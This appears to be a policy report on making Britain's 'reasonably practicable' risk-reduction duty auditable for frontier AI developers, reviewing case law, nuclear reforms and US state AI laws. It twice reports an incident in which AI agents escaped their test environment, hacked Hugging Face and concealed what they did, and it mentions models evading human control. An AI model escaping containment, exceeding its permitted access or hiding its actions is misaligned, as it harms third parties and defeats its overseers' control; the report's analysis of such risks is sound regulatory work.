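# Making a "reasonably practicable" risk reduction duty auditable for frontier AI developers

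## What a reasonably practicable duty is and what makes it auditable

In Great Britain, the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* requires employers to protect people from the risks of their business "so far as is reasonably practicable" (SFAIRP). Roughly, this means an employer must keep reducing a risk until the cost of reducing it further would be far out of proportion to the safety gained. The duty is central to the Act and applies to office staircases and nuclear reactors alike, but it sets no numerical limit and prescribes no method. A similar duty could therefore work for the companies that build the most capable AI models only if an outsider could check whether a company had met it.

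### From detailed rules to general duties

The Act grew out of a committee of inquiry that the employment secretary, Barbara Castle, appointed in May 1970 under Lord Robens, the chairman of the National Coal Board. The Robens report, *Safety and Health at Work* (1972), began with the toll of about 1,000 deaths and half a million injuries at work each year. Nine groups of statutes and nearly 500 sets of subordinate regulations already dealt with the subject, and the committee's first complaint was that "there is too much law". Some of it was obsolete, including a set of regulations from 1921 for a lead-making process that nobody used any more. *Reflections on Robens* (Ashton, 2022) repeats the committee's finding that a regulation took five years on average to get from first draft to law, and in one case fifteen.

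The committee also doubted that the rules addressed the right hazards. Most of them dealt with physical conditions such as guards and lighting, while most reported accidents came from handling materials, falling, or misusing hand tools. Perhaps one in six of these common accidents involved a breach of a specific regulation. Factory inspectors watched 140 construction sites for six months in 1966 and attributed only 50 of the 270 reportable accidents to clear breaches.

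Those figures give only limited support for general duties, because they show that detailed rules missed most common accidents but not that a general duty would have caught them. The committee also recorded that the death rate in factories had fallen from 17.5 per 100,000 workers a year in the first decade of the century to 4.5 in the 1960s, all under the old approach. Its better argument was that industry was changing faster than anyone could draft rules. The Chief Inspector of Factories wrote in 1970 that his staff now faced a system "where virtually anything is possible".

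The remedy was to put primary responsibility on those who create risks and those who work with them, and to have the state set goals. *Accidents and Apathy* (Sirrs, 2015) describes the Act that followed as a more flexible system, based on self-regulation by industry. The Trades Union Congress told the inquiry that it rejected replacing specific requirements with a general duty of care, though it later joined the employers' federation in pressing ministers to legislate quickly. The unions' objection had some merit, because an inspector can see whether a specific requirement has been met.

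Two of the Act's general duties matter most here. Section 2 requires an employer to ensure its employees' health, safety and welfare at work, so far as is reasonably practicable. It specifically mentions machinery, the handling of substances, training and the state of the workplace, but these too are goals, each qualified by the same phrase. Section 3 requires an employer, so far as is reasonably practicable, to conduct its business so that people it does not employ "who may be affected thereby" are not exposed to risks to their health or safety.

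For AI, section 3 is the closer model, since most of the people a catastrophe would kill are not the developer's staff. On its face, it already covers any AI company that employs people in Britain, but nobody has settled what it would require such a company to do. Section 6 is another useful precedent. It requires those who design or manufacture articles for use at work to carry out any research needed to discover the risks, as well as to reduce the ones they know about. That fits AI, because developers often learn what their systems can do only by testing them.

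### SFAIRP and ALARP

Engineers and inspectors more often use the term ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable". *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide for new staff at the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's main workplace safety regulator, treats ALARP and SFAIRP as interchangeable except in formal legal documents, which must use the statutory phrase. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, written for staff who make such decisions case by case, also says that both terms call for the same tests. It is convenient to call the duty SFAIRP and the level of risk it requires ALARP. The person or company that owes the duty is the dutyholder.

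The dutyholder must weigh the risk a safeguard would remove against the sacrifice it would require in money, time or trouble, starting from a presumption that it will adopt the safeguard. It may refuse only if the sacrifice would be grossly disproportionate to the risk, a test that comes from the 1949 case of Edwards v National Coal Board. HSE gives two easy examples. Spending £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, but spending the same amount to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people plainly is not. Real decisions fall in between, and for those HSE tells its staff that there is "no simple formula".

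ALARP does not mean zero risk. HSE warns its staff that harm will sometimes happen even where a company has done everything the law requires, so an accident does not prove a breach. A clean record does not prove compliance either. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) reminds its inspectors in *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, reissued in October 2025, that the possibility of harm is enough to count if it is reasonably foreseeable. An auditor therefore has to examine the decision and the reasons for it. When the risk is catastrophic, waiting for the outcome would also defeat the purpose.

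### One machine, two kinds of rule

ONR calls such duties goal-based. They state a result in qualitative terms, usually with a test of reasonableness, and let the dutyholder choose the means. A prescriptive duty specifies a definite objective (such as a numerical radiation dose), the means of compliance, or both.

Under section 14 of the *Factories Act 1961*, every dangerous part of a machine "shall be securely fenced", unless its position or construction already made it as safe as a fence would. Where the work ruled out a fixed guard, a device that automatically kept the operator clear was enough. If a lathe had an exposed moving part, an inspector had to decide whether the part was dangerous and whether it was fenced, regardless of what the fence would cost.

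Section 2 of the 1974 Act requires machinery to be safe so far as is reasonably practicable. To check this, an inspector needs to know what kinds of guard were on the market, how much each would have reduced the chance of injury, how much each would have cost and slowed work, and why the employer did no more. The duty lets employers use better devices that the drafters had not thought of, but it makes the inspector's job much harder.

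British law has more specific rules for machine guards. Regulation 11 of the 1998 work equipment regulations, headed *Dangerous parts of machinery*, ranks fixed guards first, then other guards and protection devices, then aids such as push-sticks, and finally information, training and supervision. An employer may move down the list only where the higher measure is not practicable. So detailed rules survive underneath the general duty for hazards that people understand well, and the general duty matters most where no such list exists yet.

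### Frontier AI developers

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The catastrophic risks at issue are chances of very large harm, such as mass deaths. They arise mainly through misuse, as when somebody uses a model to help create an engineered virus, and through loss of control, where a model acts in ways that its developer neither intended nor can stop. *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), describes an incident from the summer of 2026 in which agents running on an OpenAI model escaped their test environment, hacked into the machine-learning company Hugging Face and took steps to conceal what they had done. The incident was far from a catastrophe, but it was a loss of control in the ordinary sense. Experts disagree about what the risks are and how likely they are. In its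 2024 manifesto, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the companies building the most powerful models, but by October 2026 the government had not introduced them.

Suppose the 1974 wording did bind such a company, and the company is about to release a model that might give a novice real help with a biological weapon. It has added a filter that blocks dangerous questions but declines to spend three more months testing it, arguing that the delay would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. An inspector could not check this claim against a required testing period, because none exists.

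This vagueness causes less trouble than expected in most industries, because HSE settles the great majority of cases by comparing what a company does with established good practice. That shortcut is weakest for new technology, where HSE advises companies to follow good practice as far as it applies and then return to first principles, comparing the remaining risk with the sacrifice needed to reduce it.

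The comparison between risk reduction and sacrifice can break down for frontier AI. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on frontier AI safety cases, points out that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity term in a risk assessment would appear to be infinite. The paper offers the ALARP principle as a way to ease this problem, which it does up to a point. The duty compares the risk one more safeguard would remove with the sacrifice it would require, so nobody has to begin by declaring the whole risk acceptable. But an infinite harm makes that comparison unworkable too. No finite sacrifice would be disproportionate for a safeguard that cut the probability by even one in a trillion, and since not building the model is always an available safeguard, the duty would become a ban. An auditor needs either a finite value for the harm or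 a standard that doesn't multiply probability by severity.

### Four questions for an auditor

A duty is auditable if an outsider with access to the evidence can decide whether the dutyholder met it, and a second outsider would probably agree. The definition requires both access and agreement. Access is a familiar demand in AI policy: *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for third-party assessment of the leading companies, includes deep and secure access to information among its main elements, along with independent auditors. Agreement gets less attention, and it is where a reasonableness test is most exposed. Two inspectors who look at an unfenced lathe will write the same report. Two experts who look at the three-month delay may not, even with every document in front of them. (Agreement is no guarantee of truth, of course. Both inspectors could apply a bad standard in the same way.)

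For the second outsider to have a good chance of agreeing, the first has to be able to answer four questions:

1. Which options did the developer consider?
2. By what standard did it judge them?
3. What evidence supports the judgment?
4. Who may overrule it?

An auditor should examine the list of options most closely, because the easiest way to pass a test of proportion is to leave an inconvenient safeguard off the list. ONR summarises the test as asking what more the dutyholder could do and why it should not do it. For novel or complex risks, ONR expects the dutyholder to document every option it considered, including partial measures and combinations, and to start with the safest. An AI developer's list might start with not releasing the model, then releasing it only to vetted customers, then releasing it with a filter. HSE is clear that the law does not require every conceivable control,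 so an auditor also needs a way to tell whether a missing option was a serious one or a fanciful one.

A standard is of little use to an auditor if the dutyholder can choose it afterwards. British regulators have settled several parts of the standard. ONR disregards whether a particular company can afford a measure, and holds large and small dutyholders to the same standard. It also distinguishes good practice from best practice, which goes beyond what the law requires. HSE adds that a high standard does not become compulsory merely because a few employers have adopted it. This last point will matter in AI because there are only a few frontier developers, and the most careful of them could otherwise set the legal standard for the rest, or be accused of trying to. How much disproportion counts as "gross" is much less settled, and ONR concedes that there is no definitive legal guidance on it.

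No statute explicitly requires a document demonstrating that risks are ALARP. Employers with five or more staff must record the significant findings of their risk assessments, and nuclear operators must also produce an adequate safety case, meaning a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an operation is safe enough. ONR expects the safety case to include the ALARP reasoning, and cautions that a written risk assessment is not necessarily a suitable one. It also does not accept a cost-benefit calculation on its own. An AI developer's test results would likewise be evidence for an argument that someone still has to make.

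In the nuclear industry, the operator first judges what is reasonably practicable, ONR's inspectors form their own view, and a court has the final say if the dispute gets that far. Britain has no equivalent process for frontier AI. The AI Security Institute, a government body, tests new models before and after release, but the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) describes it as "not a regulator". A company that disagrees with the institute's findings can release its model anyway.

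### How the parts fit together

British regulators apply the duty using a set of tools that have a natural order. The first is a tolerability limit, a level of risk above which an activity is not allowed in normal circumstances, whatever its benefits. The limit has to be separate from the duty because a company could do everything reasonably practicable and still be left with a risk that society would not accept. Under the duty alone, it could carry on.

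Below the limit, the dutyholder compares its controls with relevant good practice, the established measures that a regulator accepts as meeting the duty for a known hazard. Where good practice does not cover the hazard, or the hazard is new or large, the dutyholder applies the cost test to each further safeguard. Under ONR's guidance, a cost-benefit analysis cannot justify an intolerable risk, and a dutyholder should not use one to reject good practice unless its alternative is at least as good. Likewise, a developer could not justify exceeding the limit by citing the money its model would make.

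The safety case then sets out the reasoning and evidence in one place, so that someone else can challenge them and, with enforcement powers, act on what they find. ONR's inspectors read a sample of the case, chosen according to risk. The dutyholder has to keep the case current because the duty lasts as long as the activity does.

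## How courts have read "reasonably practicable"

The 1974 Act uses the phrase "reasonably practicable" but never defines it. Its meaning comes from judges, who had been interpreting the same words in mining and factory statutes for decades. The words "gross disproportion" come from compensation claims by injured workers and widows, mostly under those older statutes. Prosecutions under the 1974 Act then settled what counts as a risk and who has to prove what.

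### Two roof falls

Joseph Edwards, a timberman at Marine Colliery in south Wales, was walking along an underground roadway when a mass of rock fell from the side and killed him. A fossilised tree had left a smooth, slippery surface hidden in the hard clay, and the wall had no timber supports. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required the mine's owner to make the roof and sides of such roads secure, unless the owner could show that this was not reasonably practicable. The National Coal Board argued that there had been no sign of the defect, and that if it had to line this road it would have to line every road in every mine.

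The Court of Appeal rejected the argument in Edwards v National Coal Board (1949). Only some roads needed support, and the Board had never worked out which. Lord Justice Asquith described the computation it should have made, which weighs the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it. The owner escapes liability if there is "a gross disproportion between them", with the sacrifice outweighing the risk. Lord Justice Tucker said that the greater the risk, the less weight cost should carry.

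Asquith also said that the owner must make this computation before the accident. An auditor can apply that rule by checking the date on a developer's assessment. If a company releases a model in March and works out in June why more testing would have been disproportionate, it has made the assessment too late, though a court would still want to know whether the assessment was right. A developer might also adapt the Board's argument about cost, and say that three more months of testing for this model would mean three more months for every model it builds. Under Edwards, it would have to show which models need the extra testing and count the cost of only those.

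The second case, Marshall v Gotham (1954), concerned a roof fall in a gypsum mine, caused by a rare geological fault. The company had tested the roof in the usual way but had not propped it. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, found for the company because the danger was very unusual and props would have cost a good deal and given only partial protection. Lord Reid added that because lives are at stake, courts should be slow to call a practicable precaution unreasonable.

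The judges asked whether the time, trouble and expense were "disproportionate to the risk involved", and how much security the precautions would have given. NERA Economic Consulting's *Economic impact of ONR regulation*, a review of the nuclear regulator's work, cites legal commentators who point out that none of the judges used the words "gross disproportion", although two referred to Asquith's judgment. The higher court had apparently set a lower bar for refusing a safeguard than the lower court had, without saying that the lower court was wrong, and the difference is still debated.

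Under Marshall, the comparison also includes how effective a safeguard is. There is little case for requiring a filter that a determined user can bypass in an afternoon, even if it is cheap. This gives developers a reason to understate the effectiveness of safeguards they don't want, so an auditor needs test results for the safeguards a developer rejected as well as those it adopted.

### Misuse by someone else

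Austin Rover Group v HM Inspector of Factories (1990) arose from a flash fire that killed a contractor cleaning a paint-spray booth at the company's car works in Cowley. The contractors had ignored agreed precautions on the use of paint thinners. The inspector prosecuted Austin Rover under section 4 of the 1974 Act, which covers those who control premises where other people's employees work. The House of Lords held that the company had not broken its duty. A court must consider how likely the danger was. A company must guard against the ways people may reasonably be expected to behave, but need not take measures against unknown and unexpected events.

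On this reading, an AI developer's duty covers most misuse, because developers expect it. They write policies forbidding misuse and pay people to attempt it before release, whereas Austin Rover had no particular reason to expect what the contractors did.

A deliberate crime by the user would not automatically excuse the developer either. In a water-pollution case, Empress Car v National Rivers Authority (1998), an unknown person opened the unlocked tap on a company's diesel tank and the oil ran into a river. The House of Lords upheld the company's conviction for causing the pollution, reasoning that vandalism is an ordinary fact of life. Under section 3 of the 1974 Act, the prosecution has to show only that the company's activities exposed people to a risk. It does not have to prove a chain of causation that a criminal's choice could break.

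The developer could still argue that no reasonably practicable safeguard would have stopped the misuse, or that nobody could have foreseen the method. The second argument depends on how generally a court describes the event. Some user will almost certainly find a way past a filter, but the particular method may be very hard to foresee. In R v Tangerine Confectionery (2011) the Court of Appeal leaned towards the general description, holding that the prosecution need not show that the particular accident was foreseeable. So a developer that knew users kept finding new methods could not rely on one being new.

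### Danger that may not have been there

The Science Museum in London let the water treatment in its air-conditioning cooling towers lapse, so the bacterium that causes legionnaires' disease might have grown there and drifted into the street. The museum argued that the prosecution had to prove that bacteria were in the air for passers-by to inhale. The Court of Appeal disagreed in R v Board of Trustees of the Science Museum (1993), holding that "risk" in section 3 means the possibility of danger and that exposing the public to that possibility was enough.

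This ruling suits catastrophic risk better than the others. If section 3 applied, an inspector could act against a developer that had released a model with an untested filter before anyone was harmed, and without proving that any user had asked the model about weapons. The analogy is weaker on whether the danger is real. Everyone agreed that legionella kills people and that cooling towers can spread it, and the only doubt was whether it was there at the time. With a new model, experts may disagree about whether it could cause the harm at all.

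### The burden of proof

Under section 40 of the 1974 Act, once the prosecution has proved the rest of the offence, the accused must prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable. The standard of proof is the balance of probabilities, meaning more likely than not.

This is in tension with the presumption of innocence, and in R v Davies (2002) a man convicted under section 3 after a death at his plant-hire business argued that it breached the European Convention on Human Rights. The Court of Appeal upheld section 40. It reasoned that the Act regulates people who have chosen to run a business that creates risks, and that the accused has to prove something only after the prosecution has shown that the safety standard was not achieved. The court added that the accused knows what precautions it considered and what they would have cost, while a prosecutor may have no way of finding out.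 Its last reason was that the offence did not then carry a prison sentence. That still holds for companies but not for individuals, because in 2008 Parliament made prison available for most offences under the Act.

The point about knowledge is even stronger for frontier AI, because only the developer has its internal test results, its estimates of what a delay would cost and the list of safeguards its engineers proposed. An auditor who applied the same rule would treat a gap in the developer's records as the developer's failure, without needing independent evidence that a safeguard was missing.

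The rule would also be harsher on an AI company than on Mr Davies. He could call others in his trade to testify about which precautions were normal and how well they worked. A developer would have to prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable, when there is always another test it could have run and nobody may know how much that test would have reduced the risk. Some companies would respond by documenting everything, and others by doing whatever the inspector suggested, whether or not it helped. Clear guidance on which tests are enough would reduce both problems.

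### A challenge from Brussels

The European Commission, by contrast, argued that the British duty was too weak. A 1989 European directive required employers to ensure workers' safety in every aspect related to their work, and the Commission argued that "so far as is reasonably practicable" excused employers for reasons the directive did not allow. In particular, it objected to counting the cost of precautions, because the directive's preamble said that safety should not be subordinate to "purely economic considerations".

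In Commission v United Kingdom (C-127/05, 2007), the European Court of Justice dismissed the case because the Commission had not shown that the British clause broke the directive. NERA thinks the case was by no means clear cut and failed in large part because the Commission's lawyers had not fully argued it. The ruling is therefore weak authority for weighing cost against safety in principle. It does show how a gross disproportion test is politically useful, since a government accused of trading lives for money can reply that the law excuses an employer only when the cost of a precaution far outweighs the risk. Anyone proposing a similar duty for AI companies would face the same accusation, and would have a weaker answer if the cost only had to outweigh the risk. The directive no longer binds Britain, which has left the European Union.

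### Real risks and hypothetical ones

The Science Museum ruling did not settle how small a possibility could be and still count as a risk. In R v Porter (2008), a three-year-old boy jumped from steps in the playground of a private school, hurt his head and later died in hospital. Nobody had found anything wrong with the steps. A jury convicted the headmaster under section 3, but the Court of Appeal quashed the conviction because the Act is concerned with real risks, as opposed to fanciful or hypothetical ones. The judges gave no clear test for telling them apart, but they gave weight to the absence of any earlier accident in circumstances that recurred every day.

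In R v Chargot (2008), the House of Lords considered the death of a worker whose dumper truck tipped over on a building site. Nobody could say exactly why it had tipped. The Lords held that the prosecution had to prove that the employer had exposed the worker to a risk, but did not have to identify what the employer had done wrong. The worker's death was good evidence of that exposure. Section 40 then shifted the burden to the employer. Lord Hope limited which risks count, saying that the Act was directed at "a material risk", one that any reasonable person "would appreciate and take steps to guard against".

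The accident record helped the headmaster in Porter because children had used the steps every day without serious harm, which was good evidence that the steps were safe. Catastrophic risks from AI have no comparable record. A model that has been on sale for six weeks without causing a catastrophe provides very little evidence about an event that might happen once in fifty years. The absence of past disasters should therefore count for much less than it did in Porter, and a court would have to look at how the model could cause one.

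Some AI risks would probably qualify. If a developer's tests show that a model gives novices real help with a biological weapon, the public faces a danger with a known cause, much as it did with the cooling towers. Limited loss of control is also hard to call hypothetical after the OpenAI agents' escape in the summer of 2026. Human extinction caused by a far more capable system is much less certain to qualify. Some serious researchers expect it and others dismiss it, so Lord Hope's phrase "any reasonable person" does not settle the question. A prosecutor would do better to allege a more modest risk that the same safeguard would address.

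A developer's own statements might settle whether a risk was more than fanciful. A company that has told ministers its models could help somebody kill thousands of people can hardly tell a court otherwise. This gives its lawyers a reason to keep such statements vague, so an auditor should compare what the company publishes with what its researchers write to each other.

### The "unjustified gloss"

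In *Baker v Quantum Clothing* (2011), Lord Mance, who gave the UK Supreme Court's leading judgment, held that both "safe" and "reasonably practicable" depended on the general knowledge and standards of the time. The case concerned section 29(1) of the *Factories Act 1961*, which required workplaces to be safe so far as is reasonably practicable. Mrs Baker worked in a knitting factory from 1971 to 1989, in noise of between 85 and 90 decibels, and lost some of her hearing. An official code of practice from 1972 had recommended a limit of 90 decibels. She sued under section 29(1) and for negligence. According to the Supreme Court's summary, the Court of Appeal found for her and treated the statutory duty as stricter than ordinary negligence law. The Supreme Court reversed that decision by three votes to two.

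In paragraph 84, Lord Mance criticised Lady Justice Smith's remark in the court below that there must be "at least a substantial disproportion" before an employer could refuse a precaution. He called this "an unjustified gloss on statutory wording", which required the employer only to show that it had done all that was reasonably practicable. Lord Kerr, dissenting, said the employer had to establish gross disproportion. Lord Dyson, who sided with Lord Mance, quoted Tucker's words from Edwards but not Asquith's.

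Reformers have relied heavily on paragraph 84. Nail's *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk* (2025), written for the law firm Burges Salmon, presents it as the court's verdict on the gross disproportion test. Lord Mance quoted the words "substantial disproportion", but his objection must also cover the stronger phrase, because it was aimed at remarks in cases older than Marshall. His criticism may not bind later courts, since only the reasoning a court needs for its decision does so, and NERA notes that gross disproportion was not a significant issue in the case. Later in 2011, in Tangerine, the Court of Appeal referred to Baker and listed the foreseeable risk, the gravity of the injury and the implications of the suggested precautions, without mentioning disproportion.

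A careful AI developer should therefore assume that a court might apply either test. An auditor could record whether the developer's decision to refuse a safeguard fails both tests or only the stricter one. If both tests give the same answer, uncertainty about which one a court would apply doesn't affect the result.

In Baker, an employer's liability also depended on how much it knew. The Court of Appeal held employers with average knowledge liable in negligence from January 1988, and those with greater than average knowledge from late 1983. The Supreme Court changed the dates but kept the distinction. Frontier developers know more about their models than anyone else does, so following an official code might protect a small company but not a large one whose own tests had shown the code to be out of date.

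### The attempt to drop "gross"

In November 2025 the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) proposed to end the argument. The government had set up the taskforce, under the economist John Fingleton, to find ways of building nuclear projects faster and more cheaply. It called the case law inconsistent and the United Kingdom an outlier, and recommended regulations under section 50 of the 1974 Act to replace gross disproportion with what is "proportionate". Six factors would decide that:

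- the nature of the hazard
- how likely it is to occur
- how much harm it could do, and to how many people
- the cost, time and difficulty of the measure
- any relevant guidance from a minister or regulator
- whether the measure might prevent a desirable activity.

The first four factors restate what courts already consider. The guidance factor would help an auditor by making a published document part of the legal test, but it would also let a minister loosen the test by rewriting the guidance. The last factor closely follows section 1 of the Compensation Act 2006, which lets courts consider the same thing in negligence claims. This factor matters most for AI because Asquith weighed the owner's sacrifice against the risk, and a developer could now add society's sacrifice. Delaying a powerful model postpones any good it might do, so a company could cite future medical discoveries against almost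 any safeguard, and an auditor could not check the claim.

NERA gives the best argument for the change, taken from the transport safety expert Andrew Evans. In 1949 there was no official value for preventing a death. Edwards's widow received £984 in compensation, about £27,000 in 2009 prices, and Evans supposes that the judges had such figures in mind. By 2009 the official value of preventing a fatality was about 60 times her award in real terms. A cost only in proportion to that value would have looked grossly disproportionate in 1949, so on this view the law now counts the margin twice, once in the higher value and again in the gross disproportion test. The argument is plausible, but it rests on a guess about Asquith's thinking, and NERA admits that there is no information on what baseline he used. His sentence compares risk with sacrifice and doesn't mention compensation.

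The rail regulator answers that Parliament would have used different words in 1974 if it had wanted a different test. This argument holds only if the phrase had a settled meaning by then, and Marshall suggests it did not.

Among opponents, 39 Essex Chambers' *A "Radical Reset" or Regulatory Recalibration?* (2026) calls caution a foundational principle where failure could be catastrophic. It warns that treating caution as inefficiency shifts the baseline against which regulators judge what is proportionate. The trade union Prospect, in *Time to stop talking and start acting*, denies that regulation is the greatest obstacle to nuclear power. In *Further comments from non-government organisation members of the ONR-NGO Forum* (2025), campaign groups complained that the taskforce's interim report presented no evidence for its findings. NERA favours the language of proportion but thought HSE and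 ONR were justified in resisting a more precise definition, because circumstances vary too much. It also expected the change to leave most outcomes much the same.

For frontier AI, the opponents have the stronger case about how strict the test should be. Nuclear engineers can base their estimates on decades of data, while an AI developer's estimate of a catastrophic risk could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred. A wide margin in favour of safety offers some protection against such errors, but it does not make the duty easier to audit. Two auditors can disagree about whether a cost is grossly disproportionate as easily as about whether it is disproportionate, and perhaps more easily, since nobody has defined "gross". A written definition would help auditors most, whatever threshold it set.

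In *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), published on 13 March, the UK government accepted the recommendation. It named section 15 of the Act instead of section 50, but the difference is small because section 15 contains the power to make health and safety regulations and section 50 sets out the procedure. The government promised to consult industry and unions by the summer, to keep the existing level of protection and to finish before the end of 2026. If protection stays the same, the new wording can change few decisions, and its benefit would be clarity.

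The timetable appears to have slipped. Wangmo (2026), in *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*, reported on 30 September that a think tank, the Centre for British Progress, had found significant progress on only 10 of the taskforce's 47 recommendations, with some definitions of risk more than 90 days late. World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (2026), also from September, said all the reforms were expected by the end of 2027 but did not mention the new definition. In late November, Bradstock (2026), in *UK Races to Rewrite Nuclear Rules by 2027*, still gave that date for the overhaul. Until regulations take effect, the courts' interpretation of the duty still applies.

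The reform may not cover AI. The government said it wanted to help "employers in the nuclear industry", and section 15 allows ministers to modify the Act's general duties for a specified class of case. If the new definition covered only the nuclear industry, Edwards, Marshall and Baker would still apply to every other employer. But ministers might be able to use the same power to write a definition for AI developers without a new Act, at least for health and safety risks that arise from people's work.

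### Whether section 3 already applies

No court has decided whether section 3 covers the release of an AI model, but the wording is broad. It applies to how an employer conducts its "undertaking". In R v Mara (1987), a cleaning company left its machines at a shop and let the shop's staff use them. A defective cable electrocuted one of the staff while no cleaner was present. The Court of Appeal held that leaving the machines for others to use was part of how the company conducted its business. A developer that runs a model on its own servers for paying customers has a closer connection with the danger than the cleaning company had. The connection is weaker if the developer publishes the model for anyone to download, because the developer then resembles a manufacturer that has sold its product.

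Geography is a bigger obstacle, because the Act applies to Great Britain, with some extensions offshore. Google DeepMind is headquartered in London, and decisions its staff make there about testing or release seem to count as conducting an undertaking in Britain. A company that trains and runs its models in California and merely sells access to British customers could argue that it conducts no undertaking in Britain, even if the people at risk are British. If that argument succeeded, section 3 would bind developers according to where their staff work, and a company could reduce its legal exposure by moving its safety team abroad.

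The duty also covers only health and safety. It would apply to a model that helped spread a disease or disabled a hospital's equipment, but not to one that emptied bank accounts.

A prosecution under section 3 is therefore conceivable for a developer with substantial operations in Britain. But it would be a poor way to find out what the duty requires, because the company would learn the standard only at trial, perhaps years after the release, and the jury would have no established practice to compare the company's decision with. In Edwards, there was at least a rule that mine roads must be secure. For AI, any equivalent has to come from laws and company policies written specifically for it.

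## What AI laws, proposals and company policies require today

By late 2026, three American states had passed laws on frontier AI safety, and the European Union had a code of practice backed by its AI Act. The state laws require large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, which is their own policy for assessing and managing severe risks. These laws differ from a duty to reduce risk so far as is reasonably practicable because they let the developer decide how much safety to promise. The table compares the central wording of each law or proposal with that of the 1974 Act.

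| Law or proposal | Central wording | What it demands | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 (Britain) | "so far as is reasonably practicable" | Risk reduction | An inspector, then a court |
| SB 53 (California) | "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework | Disclosure, and adherence to the developer's own policy | The state attorney general, then a court |
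| RAISE Act as first passed (New York) | No deployment that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm" | A limit on risk | The state attorney general, then a court |
| RAISE Act as amended (New York) | Almost the same as SB 53 | Disclosure and adherence | A new state office and the attorney general, then a court |
| Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Illinois) | Similar to SB 53, plus a yearly audit | Disclosure and adherence, with an outside check | An independent auditor, from 2028 |
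| Code of Practice, safety and security chapter (EU) | Proceed only if the risks are acceptable | Risk reduction, to a level the developer defines and justifies | The EU's AI Office |
| Duty of care (US Senate, under discussion in September 2026) | "reasonable precautions" | Risk reduction, with proof on request | The commerce secretary |

### California

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Its heaviest duties apply to companies that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. The law's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists ten subjects that each of these companies must cover in its safety framework. They include the thresholds at which the company considers a model dangerous, the safeguards it applies, the security of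 unreleased models and the risks of using models inside the company.

The framework must describe how the company "approaches" each subject, but the Act sets no minimum for any of them. The company that declines to spend three more months testing its filter against questions about biological weapons has broken the law if its framework promises those three months. If the framework promises only "appropriate" testing, the state would struggle to prove a breach.

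The company can also rewrite its framework, and has 30 days to publish a material change and a justification for it. On the wording of the Act, it could apparently drop the testing commitment one week, release the model the next and justify the change afterwards. It would still have to publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results by the time it releases the model, so an attentive outsider might notice that something was missing.

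The Act is more precise about which risks count. A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must do this by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading human control. Lord Hope also used the word "material" to limit the 1974 Act, and California's figures make it easier to apply. But those figures cover only the severity of the harm, so an auditor still has no threshold for its likelihood.

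The closest wording to the British duty is in the legislature's statement of intent, which says that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to the scale of the foreseeable risks. A court might use that sentence to interpret the Act, but the sentence imposes no duty. The legislature deliberately left one out. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent critical harms. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)*, calls the new bill much narrower than SB 1047 and "very light-touch".

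As a result, employees can report some dangers that the state cannot act on. The Act protects staff responsible for managing these risks if they report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no rule. But if the company has followed its framework and reported honestly, the attorney general can do nothing about the danger itself under the Act. The maximum penalty for a violation is $1 million, at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to owe the full duties.

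SB 53's supporters would reply that it was meant to produce evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes an approach in which companies design their own risk management, because they hold most of the expertise, and government bodies verify their claims. The evidence would then inform later policy. This is a fair defence of SB 53 as a first law, but it also means that an auditor can learn little from a developer's compliance with SB 53 about whether it has reduced its risks enough.

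### New York and Illinois

New York came closer to a real duty to limit risk. *New York State Senate passes RAISE Act* (2025), by the law firm Willkie, describes a bill that would have required large developers to put safeguards in place against unreasonable risks of critical harm. The bill would also have banned them from deploying a model that created such a risk.

That ban limits the total risk left over, whereas the British duty requires a company to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable. A developer whose model posed a small risk could comply with the ban but breach the British duty by omitting a cheap safeguard that would have reduced the risk further. A developer could also take every reasonably practicable precaution and still exceed the ban's limit, so a good law would probably include both tests, as British nuclear regulation does.

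The ban never took effect. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amendments removed the ban. From January 2027, large developers in New York will instead have to write, publish and follow their own frameworks, as in California.

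New York's law still differs from California's in some ways, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Companies must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will review risk assessments and incident reports, and large developers will pay for it. The department can also make rules. This may be the most important difference, because a regulator that reads every large developer's assessments could learn what good ones look like and eventually describe them in a rule. It is less clear how far the department's powers extend beyond reporting and administration.

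Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, requires a yearly independent audit of compliance. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies this audit as the law's main advance on the other two states' laws. The law takes effect in January 2027, but the framework and audit duties begin only in January 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine, a law firm, thinks the three laws together amount to a de facto national standard, since developers will operate in all three states.

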